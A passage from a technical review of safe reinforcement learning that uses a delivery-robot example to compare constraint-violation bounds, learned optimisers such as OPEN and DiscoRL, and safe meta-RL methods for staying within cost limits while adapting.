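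Mannor and colleagues also tried a heuristic for managing a computer's power use that doubles λ whenever the average cost so far is above the limit and halves it otherwise. This rule could take the robot's λ from 6 past 15 in two updates, because the 9/K_I calculation applies only to updates that add up the excess. But λ could never settle at 15, since it doubles or halves at every update, and the guarantees of their theorems don't cover this heuristic.

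### Why sublinear violation is not a hard guarantee

Violation is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, so the average violation per episode goes to zero. Ignoring constant factors, a bound of T^(2/3) means that a million trips may still include 10,000 more bumps than the limit allows.

A sublinear bound also doesn't limit when violations happen. Suppose the thaws become rarer, arriving after 10,000 trips, 100,000 trips, a million trips and so on, with a freeze between each thaw and the next. With K_I = 0.1 and an immediate best response, each thaw adds 90 bumps to the positive violation. The total grows with the logarithm of the number of trips, far more slowly than √T. Yet after every thaw, however late, the robot's bump rate is four times the limit for 600 trips, and the safe trips beforehand don't reduce the risk to people in the corridor during that time.

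Even zero positive violation would not guarantee that a hard constraint is met, because these theorems bound only the amount by which a policy's expected cost exceeds the limit. If the limit is zero, all expected cost counts as violation, but a total that grows sublinearly still allows infinitely many accidents.

In *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, Sridharan and Yoo (2024) prove that a learner can satisfy a safety constraint on every round, with high probability, even though it doesn't know the constraint at the start. For linear constraints, they achieve this with regret of order √T. Their algorithm is optimistic about reward but pessimistic about safety, so it avoids an action until the data show that the action is safe. Ding and Lavaei's bonus, by contrast, is optimistic about safety. Sridharan and Yoo assume that the constraint stays fixed, though. If it changes, evidence that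 an action was safe in the past doesn't prove that it is safe now.

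## What can a learned optimiser do that a hand-written update cannot?

A learned optimiser is an update rule for an agent's parameters that researchers train instead of writing by hand. It can respond to signals that standard formulas ignore, such as neurons that have stopped activating or a sudden drop in reward, and in several experiments it trained agents to higher returns than standard optimisers did. But it usually has no convergence proof, and nothing makes it keep the agent within a safety limit unless its own training penalised violations.

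The updates described so far are formulas with a few constants that someone has to choose before training, such as a PID controller's three gains or a restart scheme's period. Meta-learning can choose these constants automatically and adjust them during training, or it can replace the whole formula with a learned one.

### Two loops

The inner loop is ordinary training. The agent collects data D and updates its parameters θ with a rule f, which has meta-parameters ψ of its own:

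θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, ψ, Dᵢ).

In a hand-written rule, ψ might be a learning rate. In a learned optimiser, ψ is the set of weights of a neural network that computes the update. The outer loop trains ψ. It runs the inner loop, measures how well the agent did, and changes ψ so that later agents do better. (Other kinds of meta-learning train a starting policy that adapts quickly, or an agent that adapts with its parameters fixed, like those in the survey by Run and Ding.)

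For example, the robot chooses a speed v to maximise v − λv². At λ = 1, the slope of this objective is 1 − 2v. Starting from v = 0.1, where the slope is 0.8, one step with learning rate η = 0.1 brings the robot to v = 0.18. The derivative of the new objective value with respect to η, called a meta-gradient, is (1 − 2 × 0.18) × 0.8 = 0.512. It is positive, so the outer loop raises η.

Evolution finds the same number without calculus. It tries the step with η = 0.15 and with η = 0.05, gets objective values of 0.1716 and 0.1204, and divides the difference by 0.1, which again gives 0.512. With many meta-parameters, it draws a random direction ε, trains one agent with ψ + σε and another with ψ − σε, and estimates the gradient as

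(F(ψ + σε) − F(ψ − σε)) ε / (2σ),

averaged over many directions. F is the fitness, usually the agent's return at the end of training, and σ sets the size of the disturbance.

### What each method gets wrong

A real agent makes thousands of updates, and computing an exact meta-gradient requires differentiating through all of them. That takes too much computation, and the derivatives tend to explode or vanish. Practical methods therefore differentiate through only the last K updates, which biases them towards short-term gains. If extra exploration lowers the reward for 20 updates and raises it afterwards, a meta-gradient with K = 10 reflects only the drop in reward.

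Evolution avoids this bias because F can be the return at the very end. It has a milder bias because it estimates the slope of F averaged over nearby rules. Its main drawback is that it needs many complete training runs: 19,200 for 300 generations of 64 candidate rules. Fast simulators that run many agents in parallel on one processor have made this practical. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that evolution often finds better algorithms than meta-gradients do.

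### Inside OPEN

In *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?*, Goldie, Lu and colleagues (2024) designed a learned optimiser called OPEN to address three difficulties, including exploration and the non-stationarity that the learner itself causes. Exploration matters because an agent that settles too early can miss better behaviour.

The third is plasticity loss, in which a network gradually loses the ability to fit new objectives. This matters for any agent that has to relearn after a change. One symptom is dormant neurons. A neuron's dormancy score is its average absolute output divided by the average for its layer, and a low score means the neuron is inactive. With the common ReLU activation, a neuron that outputs zero on all the data receives no gradient, so ordinary training cannot revive it.

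For each parameter of the agent, OPEN takes in the following.

| Input | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Gradient, and six running averages of it with memories of different lengths | Direction and momentum |
| Current value of the parameter | Scale |
| Share of the whole training run completed | Non-stationarity over training |
| Share of the updates on the current batch completed | Step sizes within a batch |
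| Dormancy of the neuron that the parameter feeds into | Plasticity loss |
| Depth of the layer in the network | Plasticity loss |

The gradient and its averages each enter as a sign and a logarithm, which makes 19 numbers in all. They go into a small recurrent network that keeps eight memory values for every parameter of the agent. It outputs three numbers, m, e and s, and the update is

u = 0.001 m exp(0.001 e) + 0.001 s z,

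where z is fresh random noise. The noise term applies only to the policy, not to the value estimates. OPEN then subtracts the average update across parameters, for numerical stability, and moves each parameter by −u. Because s is learned, OPEN can vary the amount of noise with the state of training. The noise also stays in the parameters, so it can wake a dormant neuron that gets no gradient.

Goldie and colleagues trained OPEN by evolution, with final return as the only measure of fitness. They used the candidates' ranks instead of their raw returns, so the scale of the rewards made no difference. Training took on the order of one GPU-month, while VeLO, an earlier learned optimiser for other kinds of machine learning, took 4,000 TPU-months.

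### How well OPEN trained agents

The researchers first trained and tested OPEN on single tasks: four simplified Atari games and Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. OPEN significantly outperformed every other optimiser on three of the games. When they trained a single optimiser on all four games together, only OPEN scored higher overall than Adam, the standard hand-written optimiser, even though they had tuned Adam separately for each game.

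OPEN also transferred to some new tasks. After training on small grid worlds, it beat Adam on every unfamiliar grid world and network size tested. On Craftax-Classic, a survival game with very different rules, it did much better than Adam did with settings from the grid worlds, and only slightly worse than Adam did when tuned on the game itself.

Goldie and colleagues tested which inputs mattered by removing them one at a time and training 17 new optimisers for each version. Without the dormancy input, return fell drastically and many more neurons went dormant. Removing either of the two progress inputs also lowered return. The learned noise raised return and reduced dormancy. In a separate exploration test, it helped most on large problems.

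These results come from fixed environments, so all the non-stationarity comes from the learner itself. One of OPEN's inputs, the share of training completed, would be hard to supply in a changing environment. It requires a known end date, and a robot that works indefinitely doesn't have one. Each main experiment also relies on a single meta-training run, because more runs would have taken too much compute.

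### A one-line repair by hand

Part of a learned optimiser's advantage may come from flaws in Adam that a person can fix. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, which normally keeps steps close to a standard size. The second average responds much more slowly than the first, so if the gradient suddenly becomes far larger, the steps become too big.

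*Adam on Local Time* (Ellis, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) derives the size of the error. With the usual settings and a very large jump, the first step is √10 ≈ 3.2 times the standard size, and by the paper's formula the steps grow to about 6.6 times the standard size by the twelfth update. A thaw could cause such a jump. At λ = 6, the slope of the robot's penalised reward is 3 − 0.5 × 6 = 0 on ice and 3 − 0.2 × 6 = 1.8 once the floor dries, so Adam would overshoot towards faster driving.

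Adam uses a step counter to correct for averages that start at zero. Ellis and colleagues reset that counter whenever the objective changes, for example with each new batch of data, but keep the averages. In their analysis, this one-line change holds the steps near the standard size even after a very large jump. On a set of ten Atari games, it raised the score of a common algorithm, DQN, from 28.8% to 65.7% of human performance. Resetting the averages as well gave only 23.5%. The OPEN experiments didn't include this version of Adam, so it is unclear how much of OPEN's lead would remain against it.

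### Learning more than the optimiser

Other learned rules replace different parts of training. Learned policy optimisation (LPO) keeps an ordinary optimiser and replaces the clipping in PPO with a small network that penalises large policy changes. By design, the penalty is never negative, and both the penalty and its slope are zero when the policy hasn't changed. A theory called mirror learning provides guarantees for algorithms whose penalty meets these conditions.

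Learned policy gradient (LPG) replaces more of the hand-written update. It reads rewards, action probabilities and the agent's own predictions over a stretch of experience, and produces targets for both the policy and the predictions. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) trained LPG only on toy environments and found that it still achieved non-trivial performance on Atari games. The researchers did not specify what the predictions should mean, but LPG learned to build new predictions from old ones, much as hand-written value estimates do.

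*disco rl* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) presents a much larger successor, DiscoRL, and suggests that automated methods may lead the design of such algorithms in future. The Disco103 version was trained on 103 games. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) summarises its results as matching or exceeding those of human-designed objectives on Atari and two other benchmarks. The discovery run used 2,048 specialised processor cores for 60 hours.

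It is less clear how far this carries over to small agents and short training. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) ran Disco103 and DQN for four million steps each on six human-designed tasks, using small networks that read state vectors instead of images. Disco103 did worse than DQN on four of the six. The experiment was smaller than DiscoRL's intended scale, but its conditions may be closer to those of a robot maker with a modest budget.

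Gaspard also trained a new rule on 16 randomly generated games. The trained rule beat its untrained version on all 26 test games but lost to DQN on 25 of them. On Space Invaders, it was used to train five agents that differed only in their random starting point. Three scored between 271 and 284, while the other two scored 19 and 34, well below the untrained rule's average of 150.

### When does a learned schedule track change?

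None of these results shows how a learned rule reacts when the environment itself changes. Luketina, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* with a narrower kind of meta-learning. They kept a hand-written update and let meta-gradients adjust one constant, the amount of exploration.

In the Two Colors task, the agent collects one of two objects, and the good and bad objects swap roles every 100,000 steps. In the other task, the agent enters a new grid world every 100,000 steps, drawn from a pool of either 4 or 1,000. The experiments compared the best fixed setting with three versions of the meta-gradient. One version received no context. The other two set the constant through a small network, which took as input either recent rewards alone or recent rewards together with value estimates and prediction errors. The table gives total returns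 for an actor-critic agent and a Q-learning agent.

| Agent and task | Best fixed setting | No context | Reward context | Rich context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic, Two Colors | 1.24 | 1.32 | 1.74 | 1.79 |
| Q-learning, Two Colors | 0.58 | 1.78 | 1.93 | Not tested |
| Q-learning, 4 grid worlds | 14.77 | 14.79 | 15.00 | 16.03 |
| Q-learning, 1,000 grid worlds | 12.03 | 11.71 | 13.36 | 13.63 |

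These meta-gradients are bootstrapped, which reduces the bias towards quick results. After K updates, the agent continues for some more, and the outer loop then adjusts the meta-parameters so that the first K updates lead closer to where the longer run ended.

Without context, the learned schedule gave a large gain in only one of the four cases. The actor-critic's exploration setting stayed almost constant, even across task switches. Slow learning in the outer loop doesn't explain this, since the best outer learning rate was never the highest one tested. A meta-gradient without context has to find a good value again after every change, and may not find it until long after the change. With reward context, exploration rose sharply as soon as rewards fell, and the agent recovered sooner. The gains in the 4-world task are small compared with the variation between runs.

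The learned network also responded to trends in reward. Given falling, flat and rising series of rewards with the same average, it set a different amount of exploration for each. The derivative term in a PID controller also responds to trends, but the network learned to do so without anyone specifying the response.

In Two Colors, the meta-gradients' advantage shrank when the objects switched as often as every 50,000 steps, and no version beat the fixed setting when they switched every 25,000. The actor-critic updates every 16 steps, so at the faster rate it gets only about 1,560 updates between switches. Adding context about which states the agent had visited lowered performance, probably through overfitting.

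These agents learn to act more randomly after each change, which makes sense if only reward counts but is worrying when there is a safety limit. A robot that did the same on a newly frozen floor would try more fast trips just when its estimates of the danger were out of date.

### Outside the training distribution

A learned rule is trained only on the tasks in its outer loop. In the 2025 comparison, Goldie and colleagues produced the same kinds of rule by training neural networks directly, by distilling those networks into other networks or short formulas, and by asking a language model to propose rules as code. They then tested the rules on the training tasks and on new ones.

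For LPO, the language model's proposals did worst on the training tasks and best on the new ones. They closely resembled PPO, which the researchers had given the model as a starting point. The original recurrent version of OPEN did well on its training games but overfitted to them. On new tasks, a rule from the language model that was very similar to Adam did better, though it had the benefit of a learning rate tuned for each task. Some of the distilled formulas failed on new tasks, returning invalid numbers instead of scores.

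The language model did not perform best in every case. With a simpler, non-recurrent version of OPEN, it couldn't use the many inputs, and its rules failed badly. Goldie and colleagues conclude that training a network directly is practically the only way to get a rule that uses that many signals. So the rules that can respond to the most signals are also the hardest to inspect, which is a problem if someone has to approve them for a safety-critical system.

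Luo and Li tested Disco103 with partners that were also learning, which it had not encountered in its training. In a short navigation task, the team's return rose by 1.07. But when they paired the trained agent with the partner's original policy, the return was 0.12 lower than before training, so the agent itself had not improved. Disco103 did better in a cooking game, where agents trained with it scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 2.99 for agents trained with a multi-agent version of PPO. Luo and Li describe their findings as laws, which seems too strong for a few simulated tasks, but the mixed results suggest that success on the training tasks is a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere.

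### Expressiveness without a guarantee

A learned rule can represent responses that a fixed formula can't. With memory and several running averages as inputs, it could damp oscillation, act on a rising cost before any violation, and combine signals in ways no PID controller does. Suppose the robot's price update also received b, the number of bumps per fast trip. The right price is 3/b, which is 6 on ice and 15 on a dry floor. After a thaw, the update could estimate b from 20 fast trips and move λ directly to about 15. Those trips would exceed the limit by 3 bumps in total, compared with 90 for the integral update at K_I = 0.1. A person could write this rule because the robot's formula is known, but learning is useful where nobody knows the formula.

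A learned optimiser changes how training proceeds, but the costs, the information in the state and the form of the constraint still determine which limits a designer can state.

Convergence is harder to establish for a learned rule. For the PID update, we can write down the robot's equation and find the friction in it. OPEN has about 1,000 weights and keeps eight memory values per parameter, and nobody has a comparable equation for it. It also may not stay at a solution. Gradient descent stops where the gradient is zero, but OPEN's network can still output a nonzero update there, and OPEN adds noise to it. In the small exploration problems, the learned noise slightly lowered the return, perhaps because OPEN kept exploring after the agent had found the maximum reward.

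Restricting what the outer loop may learn can preserve some theoretical guarantees. LPO does this, although the mirror-learning guarantees cover only reward, not cost. A designer can also keep a hand-written formula and learn only its constants, as Calian and colleagues do for the learning rate of a Lagrange multiplier. The constants can then be confined to a safe range. In the robot's table, for instance, capping K_P at 75 would rule out the settings that make the swings grow. But a proof for constant gains doesn't automatically cover gains that keep changing.

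The outer objective matters most for safety. OPEN's outer loop scores only final return, and Goldie and colleagues observed that it sometimes gave up early reward for a better final result. Such a loop would also favour a rule that causes early harm if it led to a higher final return. It would score a rule that leaves the robot always driving fast, with a reward of 4, above one that leaves it at the limit, with a reward of 1.75.

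Adding a penalty in the inner loop doesn't solve this. At λ = 16 on a dry floor, the slope of the penalised reward is −0.2, so gradient descent on the penalised loss would reduce p. A learned optimiser receives that slope only as an input, so it can still raise p. A rule that does so earns more final reward, and evolution will select it.

Including the final cost in the outer objective would still ignore harm during training, such as the robot's roughly 650 bumps over 10,000 training trips. Counting every excess during training would come closer, but the designer would again have to choose how heavily to weight violations, and the result would hold only on average over the training tasks. The search would also have to stay in simulation, because 19,200 training runs at 650 bumps each would cause about 12.5 million bumps. The finished rule would then be outside its training distribution when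 it was first used on a real floor.

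## Can a meta-learned policy stay within the limit while it adapts?

A meta-learned policy can keep its average cost within the limit throughout adaptation if it starts from a policy that is safe in every condition it may meet and moves away from it only as fast as the evidence allows. The proof assumes that the new task resembles the training tasks, and it covers only the average cost, not the cost of each step. Many other guarantees cover only the policy that adaptation produces, and leave out the first episodes after a change, when the agent still acts on what it learned before.

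The methods in this section use a hand-written update rule, unlike the learned rules of the previous section. They learn where the agent should start, or how to recognise the current conditions.

### A good start or a good guess

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017, learns a starting point. From shared parameters θ, the agent takes one or more gradient steps on task i,

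φᵢ = θ + α∇Jᵢ(θ),

and the outer loop adjusts θ to maximise the average of Jᵢ(φᵢ) over the training tasks. The score depends on how well the agent does after these steps, not before them.

Another approach keeps the parameters fixed and estimates the context, a compact description of the current conditions, from recent experience. The policy takes this estimate as an extra input. If the delivery robot's estimate starts at 50% dry floor and 50% icy, a fast trip with a bump raises the probability of ice to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 71%. A fast trip without a bump lowers it to about 38%. The robot needs roughly 15 fast trips to reach 95% confidence. Slow trips never cause bumps on either floor, so the robot has to drive fast to learn how dangerous fast driving is.

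The reward doesn't distinguish the floors either, since a fast trip earns 4 on both. Guan, Xue and colleagues address this kind of ambiguity in COSTA, which learns from recorded data and trains the context estimate to separate tasks by their safety constraints. Moeini, Kwon and Bozkurt (2025), in *Safe In-context Reinforcement Learning*, also let the agent adapt through its history without changing its parameters, but they use a CMDP constraint, which limits average cost.

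### The first trips after a change

Suppose the robot updates its policy after every 100 trips and can change its probability p of driving fast by at most 0.05 each time. With three updates, it can reach the best policy for either floor from any start between p = 0.1 and p = 0.25. All these starts score the same under an objective that measures only the adapted policy. But a robot that starts at 0.25 on ice causes 15 more bumps than the limit allows before it gets down to 0.1. If it starts at 0.1, it never exceeds the limit on either floor, though on a dry floor it gives up 90 in reward on the way to 0.25.

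A context estimate can shorten this period but not remove it. If the robot is 99% sure that the floor is dry when the floor freezes, it needs about 20 fast trips before ice becomes the more likely explanation. At p = 0.25, that means 80 trips and 6 bumps over the limit, unless something forecasts the freeze.

Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, define safe exploration as requiring every policy the agent uses on the new task, including the first, to meet the limit. This is a useful test for the methods below, although it limits only each policy's expected cost.

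### Constrained updates inside MAML

*Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming* (Cho and Sun, 2023) replaces MAML's gradient steps with CPO, which imposes the cost limit on each policy update. One round of the method, Meta-CPO, works as follows.

1. The algorithm samples five tasks, which may differ in their layout or number of hazards.
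2. For each task, it copies θ and makes five CPO updates. Each update looks for new parameters φ that maximise gᵀ(φ − φₖ), subject to b + aᵀ(φ − φₖ) ≤ 0 and a bound on the size of the step. Here g and a are the slopes of reward and cost, and b is the current cost minus the limit.
3. The algorithm works out how the five adapted policies would change if θ changed slightly.
4. It then makes a CPO update on θ itself, to raise the average reward of the adapted policies while keeping their average cost within the limit.

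The third step is the difficult one because a CPO update is the solution of an optimisation problem, not a simple formula. With CPO's linear approximations, that problem is convex and its solution satisfies a known set of equations. Differentiating those equations gives a linear system that relates small changes in g, a and b to changes in the solution. The chain rule then combines the results over the five updates.

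One update on a dry floor takes the robot from p = 0.07 to 0.12, where the bound on the step stops it. Starting 0.01 higher would make it end 0.01 higher, so the derivative of the final p with respect to the starting p is 1. On ice, the cost limit stops it at 0.1 from any nearby start, so the derivative is 0. With three updates, the derivative is 0 on both floors for every start strictly between 0.1 and 0.25. The outer loop then gets no gradient toward a safer start, because its constraint applies to the adapted policies.

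That constraint also averages over tasks, so an adapted policy that causes 0.06 bumps per trip on ice can pass if another causes 0.04 on a dry floor.

Cho and Sun argue that the starting policy never gets worse from one round to the next, as long as the inner updates stay close enough to it, and that the same argument applies to cost. Even if this holds, the cost can fall steadily and still exceed the limit. For example, a drop from 60 to 40 leaves it well above a limit of 25.

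The implementation weakens the argument further. The software that differentiates the convex program couldn't handle CPO's usual bound on the change in behaviour, so Cho and Sun bounded the change in parameters instead. They acknowledge that this can compromise the guarantee, and use several inner updates to reduce the problem. The same change in parameters can change behaviour by very different amounts. If a policy takes an action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), increasing θ from 0 to 1 raises p from 0.5 to 0.73, but increasing θ from −4 to −3 raises p only from 0.018 to 0.047. The software also limited them to small policy networks, with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units.

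The experiments used three tasks built with Safety Gym: a point robot that runs in a circle, a car that runs in a circle among hazards, and a point robot that must press the right button. Most of the test conditions were outside the training ranges. For the circling point robot, the circle's radius was 1.0 to 1.5 in training and 2.0 to 2.5 in testing. The car faced 3 to 7 hazards in training and 7 to 12 in testing, and its cost limit dropped from 10 to 5.

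Meta-CPO adapted quickly and met the limits, while ordinary CPO was unstable on the test tasks. This is encouraging, but the curves average only three training runs. The tighter limit is also an easy change to adapt to because it enters every update directly through b, whereas a robot gets no such direct signal when its floor freezes. Ni and Kamgarpour note that the method does not address safe exploration on the test task.

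### A safety critic in the outer loop

Daaboul, Kuhm and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Meta Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, put more emphasis on the safety of the starting policy. Their method, constrained MAML (C-MAML), also adapts the agent to each task with a constrained algorithm, and it works with different safe reinforcement learning algorithms. The outer loop adds a safety critic, a learned estimate of danger shared across all tasks, to make the starting policy safer. They also want the agent to respect constraints during meta-training, whereas many other methods run that phase in simulation.

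The practical version of C-MAML avoids differentiating through the inner updates by using first-order meta-gradients, which treat the derivative of each update with respect to the start as 1. This saves a great deal of computation. For the robot, the approximation would be right on the dry floor but wrong on ice, where the cost limit makes the true derivative 0. The critic could partly correct for this error because it evaluates the start directly.

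Daaboul and colleagues assume that all tasks have the same transition probabilities and differ only in their rewards, costs and limits. A new house rule about bumps fits this assumption, but a frozen floor on which the wheels skid violates it, and a critic that learned on dry floors may rate a fast turn as safe when it no longer is. *MESA* (2021) learns from recorded data and adapts the safety critic itself to new dynamics and faults, but someone must first record a small set of transitions in the new environment.

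### Inferring the current dynamics

*Context-aware Safe Reinforcement Learning For Non-stationary Environments* (Chen, Liu and Zhu, 2021) presents CASRL, a method designed for disturbances that change over time. CASRL infers the environment's current dynamics and plans accordingly, instead of adapting a policy by gradient steps. A latent-variable model (one that explains the data through a few hidden quantities) turns recent transitions into a probability distribution over those dynamics. The agent then checks the constraints on simulated trajectories that reflect this uncertainty.

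While the robot is still unsure which floor it is on, it simulates a fast trip on both dry and icy floors. It can then slow down before its best guess changes from dry to icy, whereas a planner that used only the best guess would not. This protection depends on how many trajectories the agent samples. If a plan has a 1% chance of an accident, 20 independent simulations include at least one accident only about 18% of the time.

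*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) defines safety over the information space, which combines the physical state with the agent's belief about the task. For each combination, the method learns the probability that the agent will avoid unsafe regions forever. The agent uses this probability both to train its policy and to filter actions. Because the information space includes the agent's belief, the method can also credit actions that make later decisions safer by reducing uncertainty.

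This is closer to a hard constraint than a limit on expected cost is, but it is still a probability. If the agent is 90% sure that the floor is dry, a plan that is always safe on a dry floor and always causes a collision on ice has a value of 0.9.

### A bound that averages over tasks

In *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024) prove how much a good start helps. (Two of them, Yuhao Ding and Javad Lavaei, also wrote the work on restarts and variation budgets.) Within each task, the agent uses an algorithm called CRPO, which improves reward while the constraints hold and reduces cost when one doesn't. If the agent makes M updates with learning rate α, the policy that CRPO returns exceeds the limit in expectation by at most

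2K/(αM) + αB.

K is the KL divergence between the best policy and the initial policy, averaged over the states that the best policy visits. B depends on the size of the problem. With the best α, the bound is proportional to √(K/M), so halving the bound requires either four times as many updates or an initial policy with a quarter of the divergence.

After each task, the meta-learner moves the start towards the policies it has learned so far. Let D² be the average divergence from the best common start. In the ideal case, where the agent learns the best policy after each task, the average violation over T tasks is at most of the order of

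√(log T/T + D²) / √M.

As T grows, only the differences between the tasks matter. For a robot that meets dry and icy floors equally often, the best common start is p = 0.175, halfway between the two best policies, and D² is about 0.02. From p = 0.5 the average divergence is about 0.25, so starting at p = 0.175 makes the bound roughly 3.5 times smaller. But this start, though best for learning speed, is unsafe on ice, where the robot causes 0.0875 bumps per trip, 75% more than the limit allows.

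The theorem permits this because it bounds the expected violation of the policy at the end of each task, averaged over tasks, so safe tasks can cancel unsafe ones. It doesn't cover the policies the agent uses earlier in each task. It also requires the initial policy to give every action a minimum probability in every state. Without that condition, the divergence could be infinite, since the best policy might use an action that the initial policy never takes. The condition is a serious problem for a hard constraint because the initial policy must give forbidden actions some probability too.

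Khattar and colleagues also give a version for changing environments, where the best starting policy may move from task to task and the bound depends on how far it moves. But each task stays fixed while the agent works on it, and they leave non-stationary environments and zero constraint violation to future work.

They tested the method on tasks including Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, and Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing up. When the tasks were not very similar, starting from their meta-learned policy led to higher reward and fewer violations sooner than the alternatives did. On Acrobot, a policy trained on a single earlier task reached high reward but broke both constraints. Averaging earlier policies did poorly even when the tasks were similar, possibly because the tasks interfered with each other.

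### Suppressing unsafe actions at every step

In *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning*, Yuan, Xu and Zhu (2025) aim for safety throughout the learning process, including the first attempts at a new task. They apply a mask to the learned policy that reduces the probability of unsafe actions to a small value. The mask acts on every decision, so it doesn't need to wait for a policy update.

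They also assume that tasks follow a Markov process, in which the next task depends on the current one. If the floor is icy today, it will probably be icy tomorrow, so the robot can choose its starting parameters for the next task accordingly. The method learns to make this choice by solving a separate reinforcement learning problem, with tasks as states and starting parameters as actions.

Limiting the probability of an unsafe action at each step gives a stronger guarantee than limiting the average over tasks, but the risk still accumulates. If each step has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of an unsafe action, the chance of at least one in 10,000 steps is about 63%. The mask also can only suppress actions that it classifies as unsafe. If a fast turn is harmless on a dry floor but dangerous on ice, the mask has to account for the ice before the robot turns.

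In *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Zhu (2025) instead make each adaptation step safe. They derive a formula for the adapted policy and report that it ensures better reward and constraint satisfaction at every step and takes little compute. According to Ni and Kamgarpour, the guarantee assumes that the agent knows the test task. Identifying that task, such as recognizing that a robot's floor has frozen, is a large part of the problem.

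### Moving away from a safe policy

Ni and Kamgarpour drop that assumption. They allow violations during simulated training but require every policy used on the real task to stay within the limit. Their method has five steps.

1. In simulation, it samples many tasks and keeps a smaller set, chosen so that nearly every task from the training distribution is close to one in the set.
2. For each task in the set, it learns a nearly optimal policy and records its reward and cost.
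3. It also learns one safe policy that meets the limit on all tasks with a margin ξ.
4. On the real task, it picks the candidate policy with the highest recorded reward. At the start of each run, it chooses this candidate with probability α and the safe policy otherwise. At first, α is zero.
5. If the observed reward or cost differs too much from the prediction, it discards the candidate and starts again with the next one. If they agree for long enough, it raises α.

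The robot's safe policy is to drive slowly, and its first candidate is the dry-floor policy. Before the robot has any evidence, this candidate might cause a bump on every trip, so α can be at most 0.05 (the paper's rule is stricter). Over 1,000 trips at α = 0.05, the expected number of bumps is 2.5 if the floor is dry and 6.25 if it is icy. Telling a dry floor from an icy one therefore takes many trips, and the robot drives slowly on nearly all of them.

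Ni and Kamgarpour prove that a similar delay is unavoidable for some families of tasks, where any method needs as many samples as theirs, up to logarithmic factors. This requirement grows at least as fast as 1/ξ², where ξ is the margin, so halving the margin at least quadruples the number of samples. The theorem doesn't apply when the limit is zero, because that leaves no margin.

The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 26δ − 9δ ln C, where C is the number of tasks needed to cover most of the distribution. With δ = 0.001 and C = 20, this bound is 94.7%, and the algorithm would begin by sampling about 48 million simulated tasks. C can also grow exponentially with the number of unknown quantities, such as friction, load and slope, in which case training offers little advantage over learning from scratch.

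The experiment was much smaller than that. An agent crossed a 7 × 7 grid with unsafe cells, and the tasks differed only in how often a random move replaced the intended one. The researchers used the best policy for the noisiest grid as the safe policy, because any policy that meets the limit there also meets it on less noisy grids. Few real problems have a worst case that is so easy to identify. On ten test tasks, their method and three others all stayed within the limit, and theirs had about half the regret of the next best.

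The proof also assumes that the real task doesn't change during testing. Suppose the robot has settled on the dry-floor policy and made 10,000 trips when the floor freezes. The old trips still count in its average. With δ = 0.001 and a planned total of 100,000 trips, the test in step 5 would take about 12,600 more trips to reject the policy. During those trips, the robot would cause about 950 more bumps than the limit allows. A shorter memory would help, but the proof would then need to change.

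### Outside the training family

The methods also fail in different ways when the new condition is unlike anything in training.

| Method | What it limits or estimates | Average or every step? | Outside the training family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Sun | Cost of the adapted policies | Average over episodes and tasks | Updates can still reduce cost, but the first policy may be unsafe |
| Daaboul and colleagues | Cost on each task, with a shared critic for the start | Average over episodes | New dynamics can make the critic wrong |
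| CASRL | Violations in simulated trajectories | Sampled trajectories | The model may not represent the real dynamics |
| Li and colleagues | Probability of staying safe forever | All future steps, under the current belief | The belief may exclude the real task |
| Khattar and colleagues | Violation of the returned policy | Average over episodes and tasks | A distant task needs more updates and raises the average |
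| Yuan and colleagues | Probability of an unsafe action | Every step, but not zero | The mask may not recognise new dangers |
| Xu and Zhu | Cost at each adaptation step | Average over episodes, for a known task | The starting policy may not be safe |
| Ni and Kamgarpour | Cost of every policy used on the task | Average over episodes, with high probability | The safe policy may not be safe |

Suppose a floor is covered in spilled oil, where a fast trip causes 0.8 bumps. A robot trained only on dry floors and ice assigns a higher probability to ice after each bump. About ten fast trips raise that probability from 50% to more than 99%. The robot then drives fast with probability 0.1 and causes 0.08 bumps per trip, 60% over the limit, for as long as the oil remains. More data won't help, because oil isn't one of the floor types it can infer.

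A robot that adapts by constrained updates doesn't need to identify the new floor. Starting from p = 0.1, it measures 0.08 bumps per trip over the first 100 trips and lowers p to 0.0625, which meets the limit. By then it has had about 3 more bumps than the limit allows. Ni and Kamgarpour's method would eventually discard both candidates, since neither prediction fits. But if the oil made even slow driving cause 0.06 bumps per trip, their robot would exceed the limit from its first trip, while following the policy it relies on for safety.

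## What happens when meta-learning tunes the Lagrange multiplier?

Meta-learning can replace manual tuning of the Lagrange multiplier λ, but it doesn't by itself keep an agent within its limit. In the main experiment, the meta-learned version earned 42% more reward than an ordinary Lagrangian agent but also exceeded the limit by more. Its outer loop optimises the accuracy of the agent's predictions and does not directly penalise harm. Other designs could preserve the Lagrangian bound on average violation, but most are still proposals.

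Spoor and colleagues found that PID control still needs careful tuning, and tuning is harder with several limits at once. On one task with several limits, *LOCU* (2026) found that only a narrow range of PID gains, such as K_I = 0.001, tracked the limits fairly steadily.

### MetaL, line by line

MetaL, the method of Calian and colleagues, learns the rate of the ordinary multiplier update. The rate is K_I = K₀e^α, where K₀ is a constant and the outer loop adjusts α. The exponential keeps the rate positive. MetaL builds on D4PG, an algorithm that uses stored experience to train an actor network, which chooses actions, and a critic network, which predicts the return. The multiplier λ starts at 0, and each round goes as follows.

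1. The algorithm draws a recorded episode cost J_C from memory.
2. It updates the multiplier: λ′ = max(0, λ + K₀e^α(J_C − d)).
3. It draws a batch of past steps and splits it into a training part and a held-out part.
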